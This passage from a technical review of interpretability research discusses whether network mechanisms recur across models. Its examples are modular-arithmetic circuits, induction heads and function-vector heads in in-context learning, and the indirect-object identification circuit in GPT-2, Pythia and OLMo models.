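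Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without trying every input. For 45% of the networks trained on permutations of five objects, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy. They could not obtain a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. For the remaining networks, their explanation may be incomplete, or the proof may have overestimated how much small deviations from it could reduce accuracy.

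This dispute matters for any claim that a mechanism recurs. Two teams examined networks trained in the same way, and each reported that nearly all of them shared an algorithm, but the teams disagreed about what it was. Stander and colleagues found that circuits based on one type of subgroup could appear under either of two representations, depending on the run. These circuits would count as two mechanisms under the account based on representations, but as one under the account based on cosets.

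### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken and colleagues proposed a description that covers the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits. They modeled it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to recover a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to one coset, and 10 is the only number in both cosets.

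A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors except 1, so a network can't use this exact method. But at any frequency, some numbers lie close together on the circle, and McCracken and colleagues call a group of these neighbors an approximate coset. They prove that a first-layer neuron whose input follows a simple wave is active only on an approximate coset that contains the answer. Different frequencies give overlapping cosets, and the network adds up the evidence from them. They tested this description in transformers and in plain networks with up to four layers, and could usually replace the neurons' inputs with fitted waves without reducing accuracy.

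McCracken and colleagues say that they leave out low-level details. They compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store the waiting items differently. They therefore establish agreement by describing the networks more coarsely. Researchers can still use this description to predict roughly how many frequencies a network will use and to decide what to look for. But it doesn't show that Zhong and colleagues were wrong about the differences they reported. Its extension to all groups is also only a conjecture, supported by evidence from modular addition and permutations but not from the groups in between.

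*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by many of the same researchers, makes the stronger claim that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. The researchers grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and studied each group's inputs together. They included a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs formed a flat disc, the shape expected of the Pizza, and two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance.

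If that is right, one of the best-known counterexamples to universality is much weaker than it seemed. However, similar inputs to the first layer of neurons do not guarantee similar outputs, and Zhong and colleagues had measured a clear difference. On their scale from 0 to 1, their main Pizza network had 0.17 and their main Clock network 0.85. A low value means that the score for the correct answer depends heavily on the distance between a and b. A network that receives a and b side by side, instead of added together, also forms a different shape, a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the disc is a projection of the torus and place both in one family, so the agreement is again at a coarser level.

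| What researchers compare | Do the networks agree? |
|---|---|
| General plan of combining approximate cosets | Yes, in the designs McCracken and colleagues tested |
| Shape of the first-layer inputs | A disc in three designs, a torus in a fourth |
| Formula for the final scores | Clock or Pizza, depending on attention and width |
| Frequencies | No, they vary with the seed |

Each row of the table gives a legitimate answer to whether the mechanism recurs. The same difficulty arises in language models, where *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found differently connected circuits that carried out the same copying task.

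### Removing the parts that differ

The frequencies recur least across networks, but each network depends on its own. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the terms at each network's own frequencies, the transformers that added modulo 113 had an average loss of 9.42 on their training pairs. Before the removal, their test loss was below 0.000001. Guessing uniformly among the 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.73, so the damaged networks did worse than guessing. In a network trained on permutations of five objects, removing parts of the output that the theory treated as noise did no harm, which suggests that the damage in the addition networks came from losing the terms at those frequencies.

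This experiment shows that a mechanism can be essential to one network and absent from another. It does not show that each frequency is indispensable, because it removed all of a network's frequencies together. No frequency was common to all four seeds, so a researcher who kept only the shared ones would have discarded everything that produced the correct answers. Training kept components that lower the loss, as the argument from recurrence to importance assumes. But many sets of frequencies lower it equally well, so a frequency's importance in one network did not make it recur in others.

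Parts that recur can also contribute little. Zhong and colleagues found that each circle in a Pizza network usually has a partner circle, in which numbers that were opposite each other on the first circle are close together. In the network they examined most closely, the three main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy, while their three partners alone gave 16.7%. The researchers suspect that the partners help early in training and then become much less important, though they remain visible in the embeddings.

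The sign representation is a clearer case. Stander and colleagues found neurons for it in every network they trained, and Chughtai and colleagues found that it consistently formed first. But when Chughtai and colleagues removed it from the network they studied most closely, the loss rose only from 0.0000024 to 0.0009, so the network still typically gave the correct answer a probability of 99.9%. Removing the standard representation raised the loss to 7.55. Knowing whether a permutation is even only narrows the 120 possible answers to 60, while the standard representation is enough to identify the answer by itself. The sign representation probably recurs because it is easy to learn.

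## Induction heads from small to large language models

Unlike a network trained only on arithmetic, a language model has many tasks, and a component can be essential to one and almost irrelevant to another. Induction heads, which may be the best-documented recurring component in language models, are a good example. Researchers have found them in GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, and have reported similar circuits in Mamba, a design without attention. For several years they were the leading explanation of in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights. Later work confirmed that the heads recur but found that they explain less of in-context learning than researchers had thought.

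### Completing a repeated pattern

A reader who sees "Kira Voss met Tom because Kira" would guess that "Voss" might come next, even if they had never heard of Kira Voss. An induction head produces the same prediction by finding the earlier "Kira" and raising the probability of the token that followed it. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds a record of the preceding token to each position.

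| Position | Token | Record added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kira | none |
| 2 | Voss | comes after "Kira" |
| 3 | met | comes after "Voss" |
| 4 | Tom | comes after "met" |
| 5 | because | comes after "Tom" |
| 6 | Kira | comes after "because" |

At position 6, the induction head compares the current token, "Kira", with the records at earlier positions. It finds a match at position 2, attends to that position, and raises the probability of the token there, "Voss". The induction head needs the first head's output, so an ordinary one-layer transformer can't do this.

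Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head as one that, when a random sequence of tokens repeats, attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and whose output makes that token more likely (copying). The definition does not specify how the head finds the right position, and they saw signs of a second method in GPT-2. In this method, the earlier head looks for previous occurrences of the current token and passes on their position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one. In the example, it would receive "position 1" and attend to position 2. In Trott's terms, the two kinds of induction head correspond in function but not in their relations to other components.

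Most studies identify induction heads by a score based on attention. The researcher gives the model N random tokens, repeats them in the same order, and averages the attention that the head pays to the correct positions. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the formula as

I = (1/(N − 1)) · Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed over i from N + 1 to 2N − 1,

where a(i, j) is the share of attention that the head gives to position j when the model is processing position i. With N = 5, the sequence is A B C D E A B C D E. At position 6, the second A, the formula takes the attention to position 2, which holds the first B. If the four values in the sum are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the score is 0.9.

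The tokens are random, so the model cannot predict them from patterns it learned from ordinary language. But the formula measures only prefix matching, and a head can attend to the right token without making the model much more likely to predict it. One head in Olsson and colleagues' largest model scored 0.85 for prefix matching and only 0.20 for copying. On ordinary text, this head helped the model translate between English, French and German.

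### The 2022 case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and about 13 billion parameters. Each model was trained only once, so the study shows recurrence across sizes and designs but cannot show it across random seeds. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Later researchers call this measure the token-loss difference.

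In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. During the same period, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (natural-log units), then stayed about the same. At 0.4 nats, the model's typical probability for the correct 500th token is about 1.5 times its typical probability for the correct 50th.

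Induction heads would explain how predictions for particular words changed. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already occurred several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

The timing alone could not show that induction heads caused in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that models might learn to combine layers at this stage, which would let induction heads and other useful mechanisms form together. They therefore changed the architecture so that a head could match on the preceding token without using an earlier layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, which they had not done before, and deeper models developed it sooner.

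They also ablated individual heads more than 50,000 times, across different models and stages of training. In small models without layers of neurons, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. They had no ablations for the full-scale models, so there they relied on the timing, the smooth trend from small models to large ones, and examples of heads that did more than literal copying. One such head was tested on lines like "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At each new line, about 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the same type.

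Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with layers of neurons | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

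The small models had at most six layers. The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning in large models therefore depended on assuming that a component found in models of every size serves the same function in all of them.

An early study at larger scale seemed to support that assumption. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) examined OPT-66B, then the largest publicly available model of its type, with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads. They estimated each head's importance to 14 language tasks from how sensitive the model's loss was to the head's output. They could remove about 70% of the heads, starting with the least important, before average accuracy changed much. A small set of heads scored well on both prefix matching and copying, and these overlapped to varying degrees with the heads important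 to the tasks.

Bansal and colleagues found an overlap between induction heads and the heads that mattered for the tasks they tested, a result that is now mainly of historical interest. They did not remove the induction heads as a group, so the overlap does not show that the tasks depended on induction. The heads in the overlap might have mattered because of something else they did.

### Function-vector heads and few-shot accuracy

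By 2024, researchers had found a second type of head that could explain in-context learning. Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, wet → dry, tall →", for example, a model has to work out that the task is to give the opposite. The outputs of these heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make it perform the task without useful examples in the prompt.

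*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B.

Their score for function-vector heads comes from a patching experiment. They first average a head's output over many correct prompts for one task. Then they shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "dry", and run the model on this misleading prompt. They replace the head's output with the stored average and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. If it goes from 0.10 to 0.25, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt. A high score means the head's output can supply information about the task when the examples do not.

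Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads on each score, about 20 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia 6.9B. In seven of the twelve models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5% to 15%. But in most models, the function-vector heads were around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

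This complicates ablation, because removing the top 10% of heads by induction score will probably also remove many of the best function-vector heads, and any damage may come from losing those. Yin and Steinhardt therefore added a control they call exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa.

They measured few-shot accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly after worked examples in the prompt. Each prompt had ten examples and one new question, with 100 prompts for each of 19 language tasks. They had used different tasks to rank function-vector heads for the ablations. They ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads, replacing each one's output with its average across the tasks, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from ablating a matched random set of heads.

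Without exclusion, removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found, and removing function-vector heads hurt it even more. With exclusion, removing induction heads had only a small effect, and in models with more than a billion parameters it hurt accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still hurt accuracy substantially, and the gap between the effects of removing each type widened as models grew. The overall result was the same whether heads were removed by setting their outputs to zero or by replacing them with the outputs of other heads.

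In the smallest model, induction heads and function-vector heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. A researcher who studied only that model could reasonably have concluded that the two were equally important in larger models too, which would have been wrong. Induction heads appeared at every size, but their effect on few-shot accuracy declined in larger models. Their induction scores stayed fairly similar across the 12 models. In larger models, the maximum score was slightly higher and the average among the top 2% was slightly lower.

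Function-vector scores were less consistent, with no clear trend by model size and very low values in Pythia 70M and Llama 2. Researchers who judged importance by the strength and regularity of the scores would probably have concluded that induction heads mattered more.

Yin and Steinhardt say that their results challenge strong versions of universality. Induction heads appeared in all 12 models, so the challenge is to whether their role is universal. A periodic table of components could correctly list induction heads in each model and still mislead readers about what they contribute there.

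### Two measures of in-context learning

The ranking changed when Yin and Steinhardt measured the token-loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy. They compared loss at the 50th and 500th tokens over 10,000 texts, again with exclusion. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either type had no more effect than removing random heads.

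The difference between the two measures helps to explain this. A long document repeats names, phrases and technical terms, so a model can predict its 500th token better by copying what followed the current word when it appeared earlier. In the prompt about opposites, the answer to "tall" is "short", which hasn't appeared, so the model can't get it by copying. An induction head that matches the final arrow with an earlier one will promote "cold", "small" or "dry". Copying still helps the model to recognise the form of an answer.

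Olsson and colleagues knew that researchers used "in-context learning" for both abilities. They chose the token-loss difference because it did not depend on which tasks they picked, and they expected general loss to correlate on average with performance on such tasks. Yin and Steinhardt think this choice is the main reason the earlier work reached a different conclusion. They give less weight to the overlap between the heads and the use of small models.

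Both measures are valid. Induction heads are the place to look for why a model's predictions improve over the course of a long report, while function-vector heads are the first place to look for how it picks up a new task from examples. The 2022 results support a narrower claim than "induction heads drive in-context learning", which many readers took to include few-shot performance.

### High scores and uneven effects

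Even on copying, a high induction score does not guarantee a large effect. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) measured induction scores in eight small models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. The best head in each model scored from 0.869 to 0.978, while a random head would score about 0.011. By this measure, induction heads recur as reliably as any component in this literature.

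Saldaña Ulloa then set the output of each model's top-scoring head to zero, measured how much performance on a copying task fell, and compared the drop with the effect of removing each of 24 random heads. The drop was significant in OPT-125M, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M, at 9.6, 4.3 and 2.1 standard deviations above the random average. It was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models. With 24 random heads, the smallest possible p-value is 1/25, or 0.04, so "significant" here means that removing the top-scoring head hurt performance more than removing any of the 24.

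Removing the whole layer of neurons at the same depth did at least as much damage as removing the head. In Pythia 70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without those neurons and by 1.41 without the head. This shows that copying also depends on components outside the induction circuit. The head may still be important, because a layer of neurons is a much larger part of the network than one head. Across the eight models, those with higher induction scores tended to gain more from context, but the correlation of 0.57 was not statistically significant.

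Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction heads during training to see whether the models would depend on them more. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, and other versions on text mixed with short random sequences, each repeated forwards, backwards or in a direction chosen at random. All versions of a given size used the same amount of computation.

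At the two smaller sizes, the added sequences produced slightly more induction heads and caused them to appear in earlier layers, but did not consistently improve few-shot performance. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on ordinary text had more heads with some induction behaviour, and it did best on a set of 19 simple tasks such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list. Sabry and Belz distinguish between a mechanism's signature, which can be measured with scores like the induction score, and whether the mechanism is "load-bearing", meaning that performance depends on it.

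To test the second property, they removed the highest-scoring induction heads in each layer, or the same number of random heads, and measured the percentage change in accuracy on the 19 tasks.

| Model size and training data | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion, ordinary text | −22.6% | +17.0% |
| 0.13 billion, with forward repeats | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion, ordinary text | −14.6% | −4.2% |
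| 0.5 billion, with forward repeats | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion, ordinary text | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| 1 billion, with forward repeats | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At each size, removing induction heads lowered accuracy most in the model trained on ordinary text. Sabry and Belz infer that models trained this way depend on a few central heads, while training on the extra sequences produces more redundant heads. The comparison with random heads makes this less clear. At 0.5 billion parameters, the gap between the effects of removing induction heads and removing random heads is 10.4 percentage points for the model trained on ordinary text and 14.1 for the one trained with forward repeats, so by this measure the model with forward repeats is affected more. The 17% improvement after removing random heads from the smallest model also suggests considerable noise.

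The distinction is well supported. At 1 billion parameters, even the highest induction scores were well below 0.5, compared with nearly 1 in the smaller models. Removing the highest-scoring heads from the model trained on ordinary text still reduced its accuracy by a fifth. The score therefore identified heads that mattered but was a poor measure of how much they mattered. The accuracy losses need not conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's findings, because Sabry and Belz chose which heads to remove by induction score and did not exclude those that also carried function vectors.

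### Redundancy among induction heads

Olsson and colleagues noted that two heads with similar functions can hide each other's importance, so removing one may have only a weak effect. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using a two-layer attention-only transformer. The model saw two handwritten characters with random labels, then another example of one of them, and had to give the matching label, which it did with 99.99% accuracy.

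All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour. Removing any one of the seven weaker heads had almost no effect, but removing the strongest lowered accuracy to around 98%. The weaker heads could therefore replace the strongest almost completely. When the researchers kept only the strongest of the eight, accuracy was again around 98%. Removing heads one at a time would have given little sign that the model relied on induction at all. Singh and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from such removals alone, and recommend also testing what each head can do without the others.

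They then trained the same network with only one active head in the second layer. Whichever head they chose, the network still learned the task almost perfectly, but more slowly. So extra induction heads may form because they speed up learning, even when the finished network needs only one.

Larger models also show signs of redundancy. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads to the training examples that promote them, describes a form of compensation in Pythia 160M, where induction behaviour weakened considerably in some heads while it strengthened in others. In Pythia 14M, the heads mostly changed in the same direction, and by no more than about 0.1.

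Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used the weights of several models to estimate which components can pass information to one another, and grouped the heads into communities. Removing one community that contained all five of a model's induction heads reduced its ability to copy from context by 94.7%. The community also included other heads, so the induction heads may not account for the whole loss. Wang also deleted two directions from the shared list of numbers to which all the components add their output. This reduced induction ability by 82% to 96% in six models, which ranged from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Induction in all six models therefore depended heavily on two directions, even if no single head was indispensable.

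Redundancy could explain why removing one head from GPT-2 did so little. It is a weaker objection to Yin and Steinhardt's result, because they removed up to a fifth of all heads together. But in their control they left the best function-vector heads in place. Many of those heads also had fairly high induction scores and might have taken over some of the copying. Their experiment shows that few-shot accuracy can survive without most induction heads as long as the function-vector heads remain, but it does not prove that the model would manage without any induction.

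### Models that depend on them more

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, removed every head they had identified as an induction head. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on sequences of random tokens in which the next token depended on the wider pattern. For example, a sequence might repeat the blocks "b c a" and "c b a" in random order. After "c", the next token is "a" in the first block and "b" in the second, so attending equally to everything that has followed "c" is not enough to predict the next token.

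All three models learned to predict the sequences from context. Some induction heads in later layers attended mainly to tokens from the right kind of block, while those in earlier layers did not distinguish between blocks. When the researchers set the output of all the induction heads to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest lost much of its accuracy but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads made little difference.

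This is some of the strongest evidence that modern language models depend on induction heads, and the controls rule out general damage from removing so many heads as the explanation. But the task suits induction heads unusually well, because the correct next token has always appeared earlier in the sequence, after the same token, and the model only has to find the right occurrence. The result fits the finding that induction heads matter more for the token-loss difference than for few-shot accuracy. It doesn't show that a model needs them to learn a task such as giving opposites.

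Training methods can also change how much a model relies on these heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary model of 3 billion parameters with a grown model and a looped model, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The grown model began with four layers and gained more during training by duplicating existing ones. The looped model passed its activations through the same block of layers twice.

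Kapl and colleagues repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, including the exclusion control. When they removed larger shares of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more few-shot performance than the ordinary one, and their token-loss difference fell further. Function-vector heads still mattered more for few-shot performance in all three models. For predicting tokens late in a text, induction heads eventually became more important than function-vector heads in the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary one.

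The looped model finished training with average induction scores close to those of the ordinary model, even though it depended more on its induction heads. The grown model's scores were higher, but it would be misleading to treat its induction heads as having formed independently, because the training method had copied them across layers. Kapl and colleagues traced its twelve strongest induction heads back through the duplications to only four original heads, and ten of the twelve came from two of those four.

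Models can also need fewer induction heads if they have another way to copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models of 1.7 billion parameters with a component designed to copy text from the context. On random sequences of 128 tokens, these models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and they copied more accurately. Ordinary transformers may therefore develop so many induction heads partly because they lack a dedicated component for copying, which language modelling often requires.

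### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

The experiments described so far remove heads from finished models, so they would miss any contribution induction heads make earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt also tracked individual heads across eight training checkpoints of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, about the same time as the previous-token heads in Trott's study, as one would expect if the two work together. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens, and continued to strengthen until the end of training.

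Many function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training. They reached high induction scores at about the same time as the other induction heads, but these scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest two explanations for why some function-vector heads begin with high induction scores that later fall. Induction may be a simple early version of the function-vector mechanism, which replaces it once the model learns this more effective method. Alternatively, these heads may still perform induction alongside other functions, which makes their attention more varied and lowers their induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first explanation because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still seriously harms the model's performance. But that explanation does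 not account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

If the first explanation is right, induction heads could matter to few-shot learning even where a finished model hardly uses them for it. Yin and Steinhardt propose testing this directly by removing induction heads during training to see how this affects the development of function-vector heads. Singh and colleagues have already shown, in their two-layer model, that researchers can switch off chosen heads throughout training. The difficulty in a larger model would be stopping other heads from taking over the induction, which they might do if the compensation in Pythia 160M is typical.

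## The indirect-object circuit in different language models

Researchers have also asked whether whole circuits recur, including circuits in which induction heads are only one part. One much-studied circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). To get this right, a model has to detect that "John" has appeared twice and output the other name.

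### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this computation in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They put random names, places and objects into 15 sentence templates and compared the model's predictions for the indirect object ("Mary") and the subject ("John"). They mainly measured the difference between the two names' logits, which are the scores a model computes for possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the indirect object about 35 times as likely as the subject. The indirect object had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

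Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. They attributed this algorithm to 26 attention heads, which they divided into seven types.

| Type of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Records at "and" that the preceding token was "John" |
| Induction | At the second "John", attends to "and" and passes on the position of the first "John" |
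| Duplicate-token | At the second "John", attends to the first "John" and passes on its position |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | At the final "to", collects this information and steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | At the final "to", attends to "Mary" and raises its probability |
| Negative name mover | Attends to names and lowers their probability |
| Backup name mover | Takes over if a researcher removes the name movers |

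They found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only one route through the network. To test whether head A affects head B, they changed only the input B receives from A, replacing it with A's output on a sentence with three unrelated names.

The induction heads have an unusual function in this circuit. Ordinary induction at the second "John" would promote "and", the word that followed the first "John", which doesn't help predict the indirect object. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads use the output of the induction and duplicate-token heads mainly to locate the first "John". Patching in a false position did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while patching in a different name at the same position did less than 8% as much. So even a component that recurs as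 reliably as the induction head can have a different function in a new circuit.

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, compensated. The name movers normally contribute most to producing the name, but ablation alone would have hidden their importance, as with the redundant induction heads in Singh and colleagues' small model.

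The backup heads also made it hard to tell whether the circuit was complete. When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. They then searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. For some groups, the two results differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original logit difference of 3.56. The model can evidently do the task in ways that involve heads outside the circuit's 26.

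The account did support a successful prediction. If the model works by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence about Mary having a good day, and the share of cases in which the model ranked "John" above "Mary" rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the inserted sentence was about John, the share was 0.4%.

### The same steps in larger Pythia models

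Wang and colleagues' first look at GPT-2 medium was inconclusive. They again found a small set of heads that directly affected the output, but some of these heads did not attend to either name. The most systematic evidence for recurrence comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They used the Pythia models, each with 154 checkpoints saved over 300 billion tokens of training. They measured behaviour in models of up to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

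The search method estimates how much corrupting each connection between components would change the model's output. The researchers kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance on 70 indirect-object-identification (IOI) prompts, then used path patching to check what the attention heads did. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task. In the other models, name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion training tokens, as performance improved or just before.

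Individual heads did not keep their roles. In Pythia 160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Performance held up because other heads took over.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed too by measuring how much of each step the expected heads accounted for. For example, if removing all input to the name movers lowered the logit difference by 2, and removing only the input from S-inhibition heads lowered it by 1.5, the S-inhibition heads would account for 75% of that step. These scores were generally above 50% across training and in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For the final step, which produces the name, they were above 70%. No score shifted sharply when heads changed roles.

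The Pythia circuits closely but not perfectly match the one in GPT-2 small. Pythia 160M has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, although the larger models do. All the Pythia circuits use copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of words that have already appeared. GPT-2 small has similar heads, called negative name movers, but they lower the probability of the right answer. In Pythia the heads help because they mostly lower the probability of "John", the name that appears twice.

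These results are good evidence that an algorithm can persist even when different heads come to carry it out. They are weaker evidence about language models in general, because all the Pythia models share a design and a training dataset. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the shared data may be why models of different sizes learn the task at similar times. They also counted a head as part of the algorithm only if removing it lowered the logit difference, so they would have missed any head that looked like a name mover but contributed nothing.

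### Three models from different pipelines

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for such heads. The study compares three models that use about a billion parameters for each token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different text. OLMoE 1B-7B shares OLMo's general design and data but is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 64 alternative blocks of neurons (experts), and it uses eight of them for each token.

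Xu selected heads by where they attend. The "name-moving" heads, for example, are the five that attend most to the indirect object relative to the subject at the final position, whether or not they copy the indirect object. The S-inhibition heads are five that attend mostly to the subject. Xu then replaced each group's output with its average and measured the change in accuracy, which the table gives in percentage points. Accuracy is the share of 500 prompts for which the model's top prediction was the correct name. For the name-moving and S-inhibition heads, the figure in brackets is the average change from removing five random heads in the same layers, over ten random draws.

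| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-moving | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| Subject-attending | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |

The group of heads whose removal lowers accuracy most differs by model: previous-token heads in Pythia, subject-attending heads in OLMo and name-moving heads in OLMoE. Removing the previous-token heads from OLMoE has a larger effect than removing its name-moving heads, but it raises accuracy. In Pythia, five heads clearly show the name-moving pattern, but removing them raises accuracy slightly. Xu concludes that a researcher can reuse the procedure on a new model but cannot assume it will find the same circuit.

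The largest figure in the table, for the previous-token heads, needs a better control because Xu's ten-draw comparison does not cover them. Many of these heads are in early layers, where removing almost any heads can do serious damage. As a partial check, Xu also found that removing the same heads from Pythia did not affect its accuracy at completing a date range with a later year, so the ablation had not simply broken the model. But it is still unclear what the heads contribute to IOI. In GPT-2 small, previous-token heads matter because the induction heads use their output, whereas in Pythia 1B removing the induction heads lowered performance by only one point.

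The name-moving result in Pythia is also less clear than it appears, because the name-moving heads do contribute when the subject-attending heads are missing. When Xu removed both sets of heads, accuracy fell by 53 points, compared with 33 for the subject-attending heads alone. With both removed, the average logit difference went from +4.00 to −0.47, so the model slightly favoured "John". GPT-2 small also lost little when Wang and colleagues removed its name movers, so Xu's procedure might have given a similar result there.

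The models are also more similar than their accuracy scores suggest. OLMoE's accuracy starts at 58.6% because it often predicts a word such as "the" instead of either name, but it favours the right name over the wrong one in 99.6% of prompts. Removing its subject-attending heads did not lower accuracy, but it cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so "Mary" went from being about 52 times as likely as "John" to less than three times as likely. Subject-attending heads thus affect the answer in all three models, as S-inhibition heads do in GPT-2 small and in the Pythia models that Tigges and colleagues studied. They seem to play a causal role more consistently across models than any other type of head, although the size of their effect varies.

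### The other nine comparisons

Xu repeated the procedure on three more tasks, which makes twelve combinations of task and model. In one task, the model completes a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In another, it continues a sequence such as the days of the week, and in the third, it recalls which of two people lives in which city. Xu chose a new group of "task heads" for each, again based on where they attend. The table shows the group Xu judged most important in each case, with the change in accuracy.

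| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Previous-token, −82 | Subject-attending, −32 | Name-moving, −18 |
| Later year | Task heads, −69 | Task heads, −1 | Previous-token, −6 |
| Next in sequence | Task heads, −38; previous-token, −28 | Task heads, −81 | Previous-token, −58 |
| Person and city | Task heads, +37 | Previous-token, −32 | Previous-token, −38 |

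Xu says that no two of the twelve combinations share the same main group at a similar effect size. This is doubtful because OLMo and OLMoE both depend most on previous-token heads in the last row, with effects only about six points apart. The 81-point fall in OLMo shows little about sequences in particular, because all five task heads were in the model's first layer, and removing five random heads from that layer lowered accuracy by 57.5 points on average.

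The person-and-city result for Pythia shows why an attention pattern can mislead. Removing the five task heads raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of them attended mainly to the first token of the text, and only secondarily to the cities. Xu then excluded heads of that kind and chose another five, and removing those lowered accuracy by 16 points. The same exclusion failed in OLMo, where some of the heads that attended mainly to the first token also performed the task.

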